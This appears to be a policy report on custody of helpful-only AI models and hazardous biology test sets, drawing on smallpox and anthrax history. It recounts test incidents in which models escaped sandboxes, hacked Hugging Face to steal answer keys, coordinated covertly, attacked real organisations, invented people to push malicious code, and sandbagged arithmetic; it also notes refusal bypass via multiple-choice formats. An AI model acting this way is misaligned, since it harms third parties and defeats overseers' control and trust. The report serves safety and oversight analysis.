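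Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, who work at Vector, reply that nobody can be sure other countries have no hidden stocks. They add that destroying the known stocks would be pointless because scientists can probably now build the virus from its published sequence, as others have done with the related horsepox virus. But the possibility of synthesis weakens both sides' arguments. Destruction would remove less of the danger, and governments would also lose less by it, because they could recreate the virus if they urgently needed it. WHO currently prohibits any attempt to recreate it, and no laboratory outside the two repositories may hold more than 20 percent of the virus's DNA.

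### The vials in the cold room

On 1 July 2014 a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was preparing to move out of a building on the NIH campus near Washington. In a shared cold room he found 12 cardboard boxes that weren't his. They contained 327 vials made between about 1946 and 1964. Six were labelled as smallpox, and all six held live virus. The CDC destroyed them in February 2015 while WHO officials watched.

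The United States had helped lead the effort to consolidate smallpox stocks, yet for 34 years it had overlooked vials in one of its government buildings. An FDA review (2016) found that the agency had not made a complete inventory when smallpox was eradicated, or when new select-agent rules took effect in 2003. Several laboratories shared the room, and no one was responsible for everything in it. An independent panel could not establish who had put the vials there, according to CIDRAP's *Panel's smallpox sample probe yields policy recommendations, lingering questions*.

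Consolidation was still worthwhile because it removed more than 70 places where an accident could have started an outbreak. But the official total of two included only known stocks. The vials also undermine the claim that any new case after destruction would have to be deliberate, since someone could have dropped one of those boxes.

The FDA now requires departing scientists to hand over or destroy hazardous material. Each storage unit must have one named person responsible for it and an up-to-date electronic inventory. AI companies could adopt the same rules for a helpful-only model left on a former employee's server, or for old transcripts in a shared folder. They would have more stray copies to find than the FDA, because backup systems make copies automatically, but the search would be easier because a program can scan every company drive for files that match a known model. The scan would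 miss copies that somebody had altered or taken home.

### Whether refusals spoil a test of ability

Britain's AI Security Institute has argued that outside testers need the helpful-only version of a model alongside the one the public will get. It also wants testers to be able to switch filters on and off and train the model further. It reasons that a tester can't judge the risk without bringing out everything the model can do, and that refusals can hide some of it.

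The institute is right about what to measure, but testers can check how much refusals matter before asking for a helpful-only model. In April 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release, with OpenAI's biology filter off and the refusal training still in place.

| Test | What it covers | Refused by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Problems in virology experiments | None |
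| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with especially worrying viruses | 0.1% |
| World Class Bio | Very rare expert knowledge | 4.9% |
| Screening Evasion | Designing DNA that gets past screening | 23%, wholly or partly |
| ABLE | Redesigning a protein with AI tools, for a dual-use purpose | A large share, on most of its nine tasks |

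A model that refuses 4.9 percent of the questions could gain at most 4.9 points by answering those correctly too, so the tester would probably learn little more from a helpful-only version.

Other models refused far more of the pathogen test. GPT-5.4 refused 35 percent and Claude Opus 4 more than 90 percent. If a model refuses 35 percent of a test and gets 70 percent of the remaining questions right, its score without refusals could be anywhere from 45.5 to 80.5 percent. If it refuses 90 percent, the range is 7 to 97 percent, which is too wide to be useful. SecureBio also calculates scores from the answered questions alone, but this works only if the refused questions are about as hard as the answered ones, and a model may well refuse the hardest ones.

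The limits are approximate because a model can answer vaguely without refusing. SecureBio also saw GPT-5.5 decline an ABLE task and then give a partial solution.

Switching off the filter may solve much of the problem without anyone making a new model. *Evaluating calibrated refusal* (2026) found that when AI agents did biology tasks, most refusals came from the provider's filter before the agent had begun to reason. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that one GPT-5.5 setup refused 60 percent of routine tasks. The filter blocked 40 percent, and the model itself refused the other 20 percent. A tester would still need a version with weaker refusal training, or a different way of asking, for the tasks the model itself refused.

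Evaluators can sometimes measure dangerous knowledge in an ordinary model by using multiple-choice questions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on questions from WMDP, the set on subjects close to weapons work. The model chose a letter without the build-up to refusal seen in ordinary replies, and it correctly answered many questions that it refused once researchers removed the options. When they disabled the parts of the model that select the letter, refusals returned. The method may not work on larger commercial models, since Opus 4 refused most of a test that SecureBio had modelled on its multiple-choice virology exam.

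The best evidence here would be scores for both versions of a leading model on the same dangerous test. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) does something similar for open-weight models from the Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 families. It scores each model by multiplying how often it answers dangerous questions by how well it does on harmless questions about related subjects. The gap in this score between the ordinary model and a version stripped of its safeguards grew with model size.

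Part of that result is arithmetic. Suppose two models each answer 5 percent of dangerous questions normally and 95 percent without safeguards, and are as accurate on those answers as on harmless questions. If the small model gets 40 percent of harmless questions right, its score on the dangerous ones rises from 2 to 38 percent when safeguards are removed. If the large model gets 80 percent right, its score rises from 4 to 76 percent. The increase is twice as large for the large model, even though refusal training was equally effective in both. Because refusals hide more in a more capable model, the case for helpful-only testing is strongest for the most capable models, whose leak or theft would also be the most harmful.

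### What else changes when refusals go

A helpful-only model can mislead testers too. Researchers from the MATS and Anthropic fellowship programmes tested five existing ones: Jinx, the abliterated Qwen3.5, and helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They then trained their own from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, using three methods.

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
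| Examples of compliance with harmful requests, plus mathematics problems | The models complied, but some expressed harmful aims, and they often regretted their answers when asked |
| The same, plus questions about a written description of a helpful-only character | These faults became less common |
| The same, plus invented documents based on that description | The most consistent character, but the models deliberately did badly at arithmetic more often than the others |

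As a control, the researchers replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data. Harmful compliance stayed low and no serious misalignment appeared, so the compliance examples, rather than further training in general, seem to have caused the changes. Examples from some sources produced more misalignment than examples from others.

Many of the existing helpful-only models agreed with users who described delusions. Most kept helping with harmful requests even when explicitly instructed to refuse. The researchers' own models were also less likely to offer sympathy to a user who mentioned a bereavement or a breakup. Anyone who used such a model to study how a chatbot treats vulnerable people would get a misleading picture of the public version.

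The Qwen models show how large the change can be. When the researchers asked about topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, ordinary Qwen3.5 took the party's line in 72.5 percent of its replies and refused in another 21 percent. The version without refusals took the party's line in 96.5 percent, so removing the refusals did not make the answers franker, at least on this subject.

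The helpful-only Opus 4.5 had also deliberately failed at arithmetic. If a helpful-only model did the same on a biology test, its score would understate the danger, which testers use such models to avoid. It is therefore safer to test both the helpful-only and the ordinary model, and to look closely at any question where the ordinary model does better.

### What harmless questions can measure

Much biological testing already uses substitutes for hazardous material. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out overtly hazardous material. Meta tested Code World Model, a model for programming, with its own set of harmless questions that measure knowledge useful for complicated laboratory work with biological agents. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also gives the model's score on SecureBio's molecular biology test, where the model roughly equalled human experts but did no better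 than similar open-weight models. Such a comparison indicates whether a model adds to what people can already download, so it can support a decision to release the model without anyone asking it about a weapon.

Harmless questions are much less useful for showing how dangerous a model is in absolute terms. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined the tests AI companies used most. They thought the virology test was much more informative than WMDP, whose questions often resemble a science quiz. They also criticised a test in which models look for errors added to published laboratory instructions, because an attacker could read the correct version. They concluded that a low score on such tests is reassuring, but a high score is hard to interpret.

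The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues supports that conclusion, since models that beat experts on written tests did not significantly help novices complete the work. Participants with AI got usable instructions for growing cells, but they ordered DNA and other materials sooner without choosing correctly more often.

That trial also used a stand-in, a harmless gene-therapy virus. The written tests failed to predict performance in this practical work, and more dangerous written questions would probably not have predicted it any better. Similarly, the *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that the developer's planning exercise could not measure hands-on skill, access to equipment or whether the plans would work. Evaluators might therefore learn more by spending money on laboratory trials with harmless organisms than on guarding a secret answer key.

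Stand-in questions, including WMDP's, would fail when a developer has removed particular topics from a model's training. To check whether the removal worked, someone has to ask about those topics and know the right answers. Hazardous test sets are worth keeping for that purpose, but they could be short.

### Which tests need which material

Evaluators test a model's abilities, its safeguards and its tendencies (how it behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm). Each kind of test has different requirements.

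| Purpose of the test | Unfiltered model | Hazardous test set |
|---|---|---|
| Compare general biological ability | Rarely | No |
| Measure expert knowledge of dangerous agents | Only if the ordinary model refuses many questions | Yes, with answers |
| See whether an agent can complete a dangerous task | Usually | Yes |
| See whether the product refuses harmful requests | No | Requests only, without answers |
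| See whether jailbreaks work | No | Yes, with working attacks |
| Test a filter that checks answers | Useful for producing harmful answers | Yes, unless a model writes the answers during the test |
| Look for deception or sabotage in the public model | No, it could mislead | Usually not |

Tests of safeguards need the product as the public will use it. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the filter off, using BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that a model should either refuse or answer. It therefore could not tell how accurately the finished product would refuse. The results also go out of date. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes striking changes in models' results during the three months it took to finish the work. Multiple-choice questions are unsuitable for testing safeguards because they can bypass refusals.

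Testing a filter that checks a model's answers does require harmful answers. If the model refuses every harmful request, the filter has nothing to block, and testers can't tell whether it works. They can get harmful answers from a helpful-only model or from stored transcripts. Generating the answers for the test and deleting them afterwards leaves less to steal, but then another evaluator can't repeat the test on exactly the same material.

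### Keeping and deleting

Developers have published very little about how long they keep unfiltered models. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. That promise might cover a helpful-only version that many employees used, and Anthropic should say whether it does.

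A thief who has the ordinary weights can train the refusals away, so deleting a helpful-only version protects mainly against insiders. An employee would then need the weights and the computers to train them to make a new one. Deletion also matters for a version that somebody has worked hard to make more dangerous, such as the one OpenAI built from gpt-oss.

A developer that deletes a helpful-only model usually loses little, because it can train another. The new one may have different faults, though, so repeating an old test could give a different result. Keeping the training data and settings in secure storage would reduce that problem. The developer should also postpone deletion while anyone is disputing a result or investigating misuse.

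The dates for destroying the smallpox virus slipped because only destruction required agreement. A rule for AI should make deletion the default. The developer could delete each helpful-only version 90 days after its last planned test, unless someone who doesn't use the model approves a written extension that names the test and sets a new deletion date. Evaluators could apply the same rule to transcripts, deleting the dangerous text and keeping the scores.

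## How custodians have failed so far

A custodian that deletes old material on schedule still has to control the models and test sets it is using. In 2026 an AI developer, a private evaluator, a government institute and a vendor each failed at this in some way. Most of the cases were containment failures, in which a model under test acted on outside systems. Nobody has reported the theft of a model's weights in any of them.

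### OpenAI's tests and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. One was an internal research model it never intended to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left out the filters it uses in its products. The models had no direct internet connection, but they exploited previously unknown flaws in the software around the test, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said the models were looking for the test's answers and had inferred that Hugging Face might store them.

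Custodians usually guard an answer key against attackers and against developers who might train on it, but in this case the models taking the test tried to get the key. An evaluator choosing where to store answers should therefore consider what a capable model might do to reach them, and who else would be harmed if it tried.

The test's design made matters worse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a set of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may have no solution. Agents, which are copies of a model working on separate tasks, improvised a message board where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of those they discussed. Most of these agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they continued the attack because they believed the grader would also check how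 they had found it. The grader did not check this, so continuing did not raise their scores.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the models under test, also copied private evaluation data stored at Hugging Face into a public dataset, which made the incident a leak as well as a containment failure. OpenAI's summary doesn't describe the data, so readers can't judge from it how hazardous the data were.

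OpenAI had earlier warnings. Agents first got online without permission on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity before the end of the month. In early July, the agents' heavy use of the software they were exploiting caused an outage. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. They repaired the software and let testing resume, and agents were back online the day the repaired version went into service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

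OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but didn't run it on these tests. The company estimates that the version it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had by then improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

Removing safeguards for the test probably also made the attack more likely. In later experiments, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Testers who remove such protections need stronger barriers around the test than they would around the product.

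### One evaluator, three developers

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. All six involved exercises from Irregular, a company that tests models for leading developers. The exercises should have run offline, and the prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

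These models still had their refusal training, so they were not helpful-only. They lacked only the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products. Custody rules limited to helpful-only models would therefore not have covered these tests.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how one exercise affected several customers. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the target company without realising that it matched a real web domain, and a few models attacked the real site instead of the simulated one. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular has found no evidence that anyone breached a customer's own systems or leaked a customer's data.

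Irregular adds that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Even a rate that low can produce incidents, because the company runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. At that rate, an evaluator running 5,000 simulations would have roughly a one in five chance of at least one break-in.

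Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in another exercise built by the same evaluation partner. Its staff found the incident in August, in a batch of transcripts the search had overlooked, while collecting transcripts for METR to review. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. After further study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. In a simulated exercise with a similar fault, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation from the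 internet would have prevented all four incidents, but a custodian that gets the isolation wrong can't count on the model to stop by itself.

### An open connection at the UK institute

In its *Incident Report*, Britain's AISI describes a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI allowed internet access so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' hacking filters. Both choices were common practice.

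In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

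Although AISI stresses that no model escaped its sandbox, the incident was a containment failure because models acted on systems outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. Those rates are far higher than Irregular's, but the two exercises are hard to compare. AISI's models knew they could use the internet, and a mistake in some prompts led them to believe they couldn't solve the task within the rules.

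AISI's case also involved a problem with testing several companies' models in one place. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a login credential that another developer's agent had left in public, so a fault in one company's model helped another company's model misbehave. A national institute or independent steward that tests everyone's models should keep the tests separate and tell developers promptly when something goes wrong. AISI detected the activity on 28 July, and OpenAI heard about it on 3 August.

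### Unauthorised users of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that only selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group also used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. When Bloomberg reported the story, the group still had access and had been using the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks.

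Anthropic began investigating a claim of unauthorised access to its Mythos model through a vendor's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, describes Anthropic as limiting misuse through secure partner and vendor environments, but one of those environments was the weak point in this case.

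This was a fairly mild leak. Unauthorised people used the model but did not have a copy, so Anthropic could end their access by cutting the connection. The case therefore supports keeping weights in one place and letting approved users connect to them. It also shows that vetting has to cover the staff of every contractor with access.

Some developers have lost control of model weights after handing out copies. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within two weeks someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an approved early customer had leaked one of its models. Both models were weak by the standards of 2026, but neither company could recall the files.

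### Who noticed, and what changed

| Custodian | Who noticed | How long it took | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face on its own servers, then OpenAI's security team | 54 days from the first unauthorised internet access to OpenAI's alert, and eight from the break-in | Monitoring of capable models during tests, stronger isolation, and tighter control of weights |
| Irregular | Anthropic, by searching old records | About three months for the earliest incident in the first search, and seven for the January one | More manual review, more layers of detection, and plans to recheck invented names before each run |
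| AISI | Its own security team | Three days from the start of the activity, then about an hour to contain it | Internet access only with a specific justification, and monitoring during tests |
| Anthropic's vendor | Bloomberg made it public, citing a person familiar with the matter | Less than three weeks | Anthropic opened an investigation |

AISI caught its failure the fastest, but it relied on general security monitoring that flagged an unusual data transfer. No system was monitoring the exercise itself. Custodians can't rely on victims to notice an attack either. Hugging Face detected the attack on its servers, but the first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing.

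*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, was surprised that developers were not watching such tests in real time. Irregular replies, in effect, that monitoring is difficult because a hacking test is full of activity that looks like an attack, and ordinary alarms flag nearly all of it. That explains why individual actions are hard to judge, but it doesn't excuse the open connection. When a test should run offline, any internet traffic indicates a fault, whatever its purpose, and a simple alarm could catch it.

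Anthropic has since built something close to this. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Another new monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the whole environment as simulated. Monitors that check where the traffic goes are harder to mislead in this way.

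OpenAI's most useful change may be that, for the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In May, some employees saw evidence of a problem, but the information did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. The 30-minute rule would have helped only if their observation had raised an alert, so OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when to escalate concerns.

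OpenAI directly changed the custody of its research model by quarantining it. The company deactivated and encrypted the model and barred its researchers from using it. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. OpenAI promised to review its own terms for outside tests, covering isolation, monitoring and when to stop. These terms would give developers more control over evaluators, which could make tests safer but also make it easier for developers to turn away evaluators they dislike.

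### Outside reviews and official questions

OpenAI and the outside reviewers published their findings on 26 August, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. In a statement reproduced by Pacifici (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they noted in the text.

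Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks, with access to its employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. That should allow much more checking than six days did. AISI also planned to have METR review its case. Because METR is involved in all three cases, any blind spot in its methods could affect the findings about a developer, a private evaluator and a government body. AISI published its own follow-up study in October on why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

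On 7 August, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the incident at Irregular. She asked who at Meta could approve running a model with reduced hacking refusals, and how the safety controls on internal models differed from those on products. She also wanted full transcripts, a timeline and the name of any federal agency that Meta had notified. She gave the company until 7 September to reply. Meta had already promised a full retrospective.

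The senator asked about approval and internal controls, the subjects developers have disclosed least about, but her letter cannot force a company to answer. In August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details. Later that month, according to CyberScoop, Alabama's attorney general issued the company a subpoena, which can compel it to answer.

### Losses, letters and live anthrax

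Biologists have a much longer record of failures. Select-agent laboratories reported nine losses in 2024. If each occurred at a different entity, about 4 percent of the 230 registered entities reported a loss that year. But a reported loss can turn out to be an error in the records, and a release can be as small as a spill that may have exposed one worker.

Nobody publishes a comparable annual count for AI. The Irregular cases came to light because OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look, and nobody knows how many similar cases remain in the records of companies that didn't search as hard.

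The worst known failure of custody in biology probably involved someone misusing their access. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others became ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from.

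If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the attacker was an expert with years of laboratory experience and permission to handle anthrax, so stronger locks against outsiders would not have stopped him. Investigators took almost seven years to identify him. No AI case so far involves a trusted employee who set out to kill people, so we can't tell from AI cases how well custodians would cope with one. The anthrax letters are still a good reason to plan for one by requiring a second person's approval and keeping logs that the user can't edit.

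The other large failure was an honest mistake. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that should have contained only dead spores. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, which treated spores with radiation and sent them out for research. The treatment did not reliably kill the spores, and Dugway's checks missed the live ones. Over more than a decade, the site had sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories in the United States and abroad. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

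Dugway resembles Irregular more than it resembles the anthrax letters. In both cases, staff believed that a safety measure was working, one supplier's error reached many customers, and someone else found the problem. Dugway's inventory didn't reveal the error because it listed the spores as dead, just as official counts of smallpox stocks had omitted the vials found in 2014. The Defense Department stopped the shipments, and in 2017 US regulators began requiring laboratories to validate their methods for killing select agents. An AI custodian who sends out a test set with its dangerous answers removed, or a model with certain knowledge trained away, should likewise have someone else try to recover the removed material.

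### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose each holder has a 1 percent chance of a leak each year, and leaks at different holders are unrelated. The chance of five years without any leak is then about 95 percent with one holder (0.99^5), 78 percent with five (0.99^25), and 8 percent with fifty (0.99^250).

| Holders | Chance of at least one leak in five years | Yearly risk that would make a single holder equally likely to leak |
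|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 22% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |

A single store with every developer's unfiltered models and every biological test set would attract the most capable thieves, so its yearly risk of a leak would rise above 1 percent. The last column of the table shows how far the risk would have to rise before spreading the material became safer. It seems quite possible that a central store would be five times as likely to leak as one of five smaller ones. It is hard to believe that it would be 39 times as likely to leak as one of fifty, especially as it could spend far more on security. The arithmetic is therefore a good reason to avoid fifty holders, but it doesn't settle the choice between one and five.

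A thief who breaks into a central store of five developers' models may get all five, rather than the one model they would get by stealing from a developer who keeps their own. This larger potential loss counts against gathering different material in one place, even when the chance of a leak is the same.

Leaks at different holders may also be related, because holders use the same contractors, software and cloud services. Suppose five holders share one contractor, and half of each holder's 1 percent annual risk comes from it. The chance of at least one leak in five years falls from 22 to 14 percent, because some leaks that would have happened separately now happen together. But the contractor also has about a 2.5 percent chance of exposing all five at once in that time. If the holders were independent, the chance of all five leaking in the same year would be close to zero.

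Fewer but larger failures are an improvement if all five custodians keep copies of the same model, because one leak is enough to release it. If each keeps a different model, a shared failure could release all of them. Irregular's customers had different models, although the failure there was one of containment and no model leaked. The same exercise led models from several companies to attack a real site, so adding more developers as customers would not have made the failures more independent.

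A contractor may also add to the existing risk instead of replacing part of it. If it has its own 1 percent yearly chance of a leak on top of the five holders' risks, there are effectively six places to steal from, and the chance of a leak over five years is 26 percent. A licensing office that counted only the licensed holders would miss the contractor's risk.

### What so few cases can show

We can't rank the types of custodian from the 2026 cases. A developer responded more slowly than a government institute, but that compares only one incident at each. The custodians also did different amounts of risky work, and nobody knows how many tests each ran without an incident. A company that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes what it finds will also look worse than one that never searches.

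Even a perfect record on stolen weights would be weak evidence about the yearly risk. If ten companies had each guarded their weights for three years, they would have 30 company-years of experience. Even with a true risk of 9.5 percent a year, they would have no thefts in that time about one time in 20. At 9.5 percent, five holders would have a 92 percent chance of a leak within five years, the same as fifty holders at 1 percent. Ruling out a yearly risk above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 company-years without a theft. The 1 percent in the table is therefore an assumption, and the true figure could be several times higher or lower. Some thefts may also have gone unnoticed.

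Even a few cases can show that such failures are possible and suggest why they happen. At OpenAI, Irregular and AISI, models without their usual hacking filters were working on difficult exercises, and nobody was watching closely enough to stop them when they reached real systems. Moving such a test from a company to a government institute would remove none of these conditions. Blocking the connection to real systems, or monitoring it during the test, would have prevented or shortened most of the incidents, whichever of the three custodians was in charge.

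## Giving access without handing over a copy

Letting people use a model remotely on its custodian's server creates no extra copies for thieves to steal, which removes much of the reason to argue about who holds the weights. Someone still has to decide who may log in, and some tests require more than sending prompts.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the output, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets evaluators see the rest of the internals, including the activations, which are the numbers passing through the model as it produces an answer, and the gradients, which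 measure how a small change to each parameter would alter the output.

Their three access levels, AL1 to AL3, combine these depths with growing amounts of information. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What the evaluator can do to the model | What the evaluator learns | Main security risk | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it, including helpful-only and unfinished versions; read its reasoning; switch filters off | Topics in the training data, the standing instructions and tools, how the safeguards work | Misuse of the answers | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
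| AL2 | Train it on any data; see word probabilities and the filters' responses | Detailed settings, and how the developer ran its own tests | Clues to the model's size and design; leaked methods for getting round safeguards | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Read and change activations; use gradients; examine the filters directly | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | Reconstruction of parts of the model, possibly even its weights | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the results |

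Charnock and colleagues put the helpful-only model in AL1 because their scale measures how far an evaluator can see into a model or change it. An evaluator who questions a helpful-only model sends and receives text, as a customer does, and learns little about its parameters. This keeps the developer's secrets fairly safe, but the replies could include working attack software that puts the public at risk. An evaluator who reads word probabilities from a weak model has deeper access but could do almost no harm with it.

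A custodian should therefore rate each request separately for what the user could learn about the model and what the user could do with its answers. If the answers could be dangerous, the custodian should vet the user, cap the number of prompts and keep a log, even at AL1. Training access increases both risks. An evaluator who can train a model on any data can remove its refusals, and could also make it better at a dangerous task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The developer should keep any altered version on its own servers and delete it after the test.

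In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought leading developers could already offer AL2. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

### What the European code requires

The EU's voluntary code of practice provides for more access than most of the contracts developers have written. Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* entitles evaluation teams to "adequate access to the model", including activations, gradients and written reasoning where appropriate. This access also covers "the model version(s) with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", for example "a helpful-only model version, if it exists".

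The words "if it exists" mean that a developer that has never made a helpful-only version doesn't have to make one for the evaluator. That suits the aim of holding less dangerous material, but it also gives a developer a way to avoid an awkward test.

Companies that sign the code must consider how deeper access could endanger the model's security and take suitable precautions. Their duty to admit outside evaluators also allows background checks on people who might reach unreleased weights. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that an earlier draft expected "non-restrictive" access, far beyond what developers then gave a few chosen assessors under strict conditions. The final version requires "adequate" access, a term much more open to interpretation.

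The code is more specific about time, giving at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues found that Apollo Research and Britain's AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's two to three weeks before a release is also too short by this standard, while the more than five weeks that xAI reported would be enough. Embedded assessors have had longer, but most of their work is not pre-launch testing.

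With three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems. They usually can't design new tests, build the software an agent needs or repeat runs that failed. But if the period is longer, the developer may change the model before release, leaving the evaluator with results for a version nobody will use.

Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time. Suppose a model picks the right option on a multiple-choice question 70 percent of the time. An evaluator who sees only the answers could ask 100 times and still easily misestimate that rate by five percentage points. With access to the model's output probabilities, the evaluator can read the rate from a single query, provided the model answers without reasoning first.

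### Two parties with something to hide

Remote testing protects the developer's weights but exposes the evaluator's questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem. It arises when the model's owner and the evaluator each need something that the other wants to hide.

Suppose an evaluator has 200 secret virology questions and a developer has a helpful-only model that it will not release. The evaluator needs to use the model, and the developer needs the questions on its machines to run the test there. The developer may also want to read the questions before it accepts a bad score. The evaluator may want to hide its marking scheme as well, because a developer that knows exactly how the evaluator awards points can train its model to earn them.

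When the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3, they used a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully secret set. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this choice to the risk of sending secret questions through a connection that the developer runs.

Developers usually promise not to store the questions, and the European code also requires this unless the evaluator agrees otherwise. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) accept that such promises have long kept test prompts confidential, but object that the promises rest on trust. They cite a study of 31 models that found signs that about half had been trained on leaked test questions. That study looked at public mathematics tests, so it shows how easily questions get into training data, but doesn't show that developers broke their promises.

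The evaluator also has to trust that the model it tested is the one the public will get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes emerging techniques that might detect significant changes to a model's weights from its answers alone, but researchers don't yet know how reliable they are.

### One test inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave can run the test without either party seeing the other's material. The chip creates a new key each time the enclave starts and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so the company that owns the machine should see only scrambled data. The chip also has a permanent key, which its manufacturer vouches for, and uses it to sign a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. If the source code is public, anyone can build the same software and check that its fingerprint matches the signed one.

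With the method that Trask and colleagues describe, a test of the helpful-only model on the 200 virology questions would go like this:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator prepares its questions and marking code. Neither has seen anything of the other's.
2. One of them rents a suitable machine from a cloud company and starts the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but cannot look inside.
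3. Both ask the enclave for its signed fingerprint and compare it with the one they expect. They see which software is running, and no secret has yet gone in.
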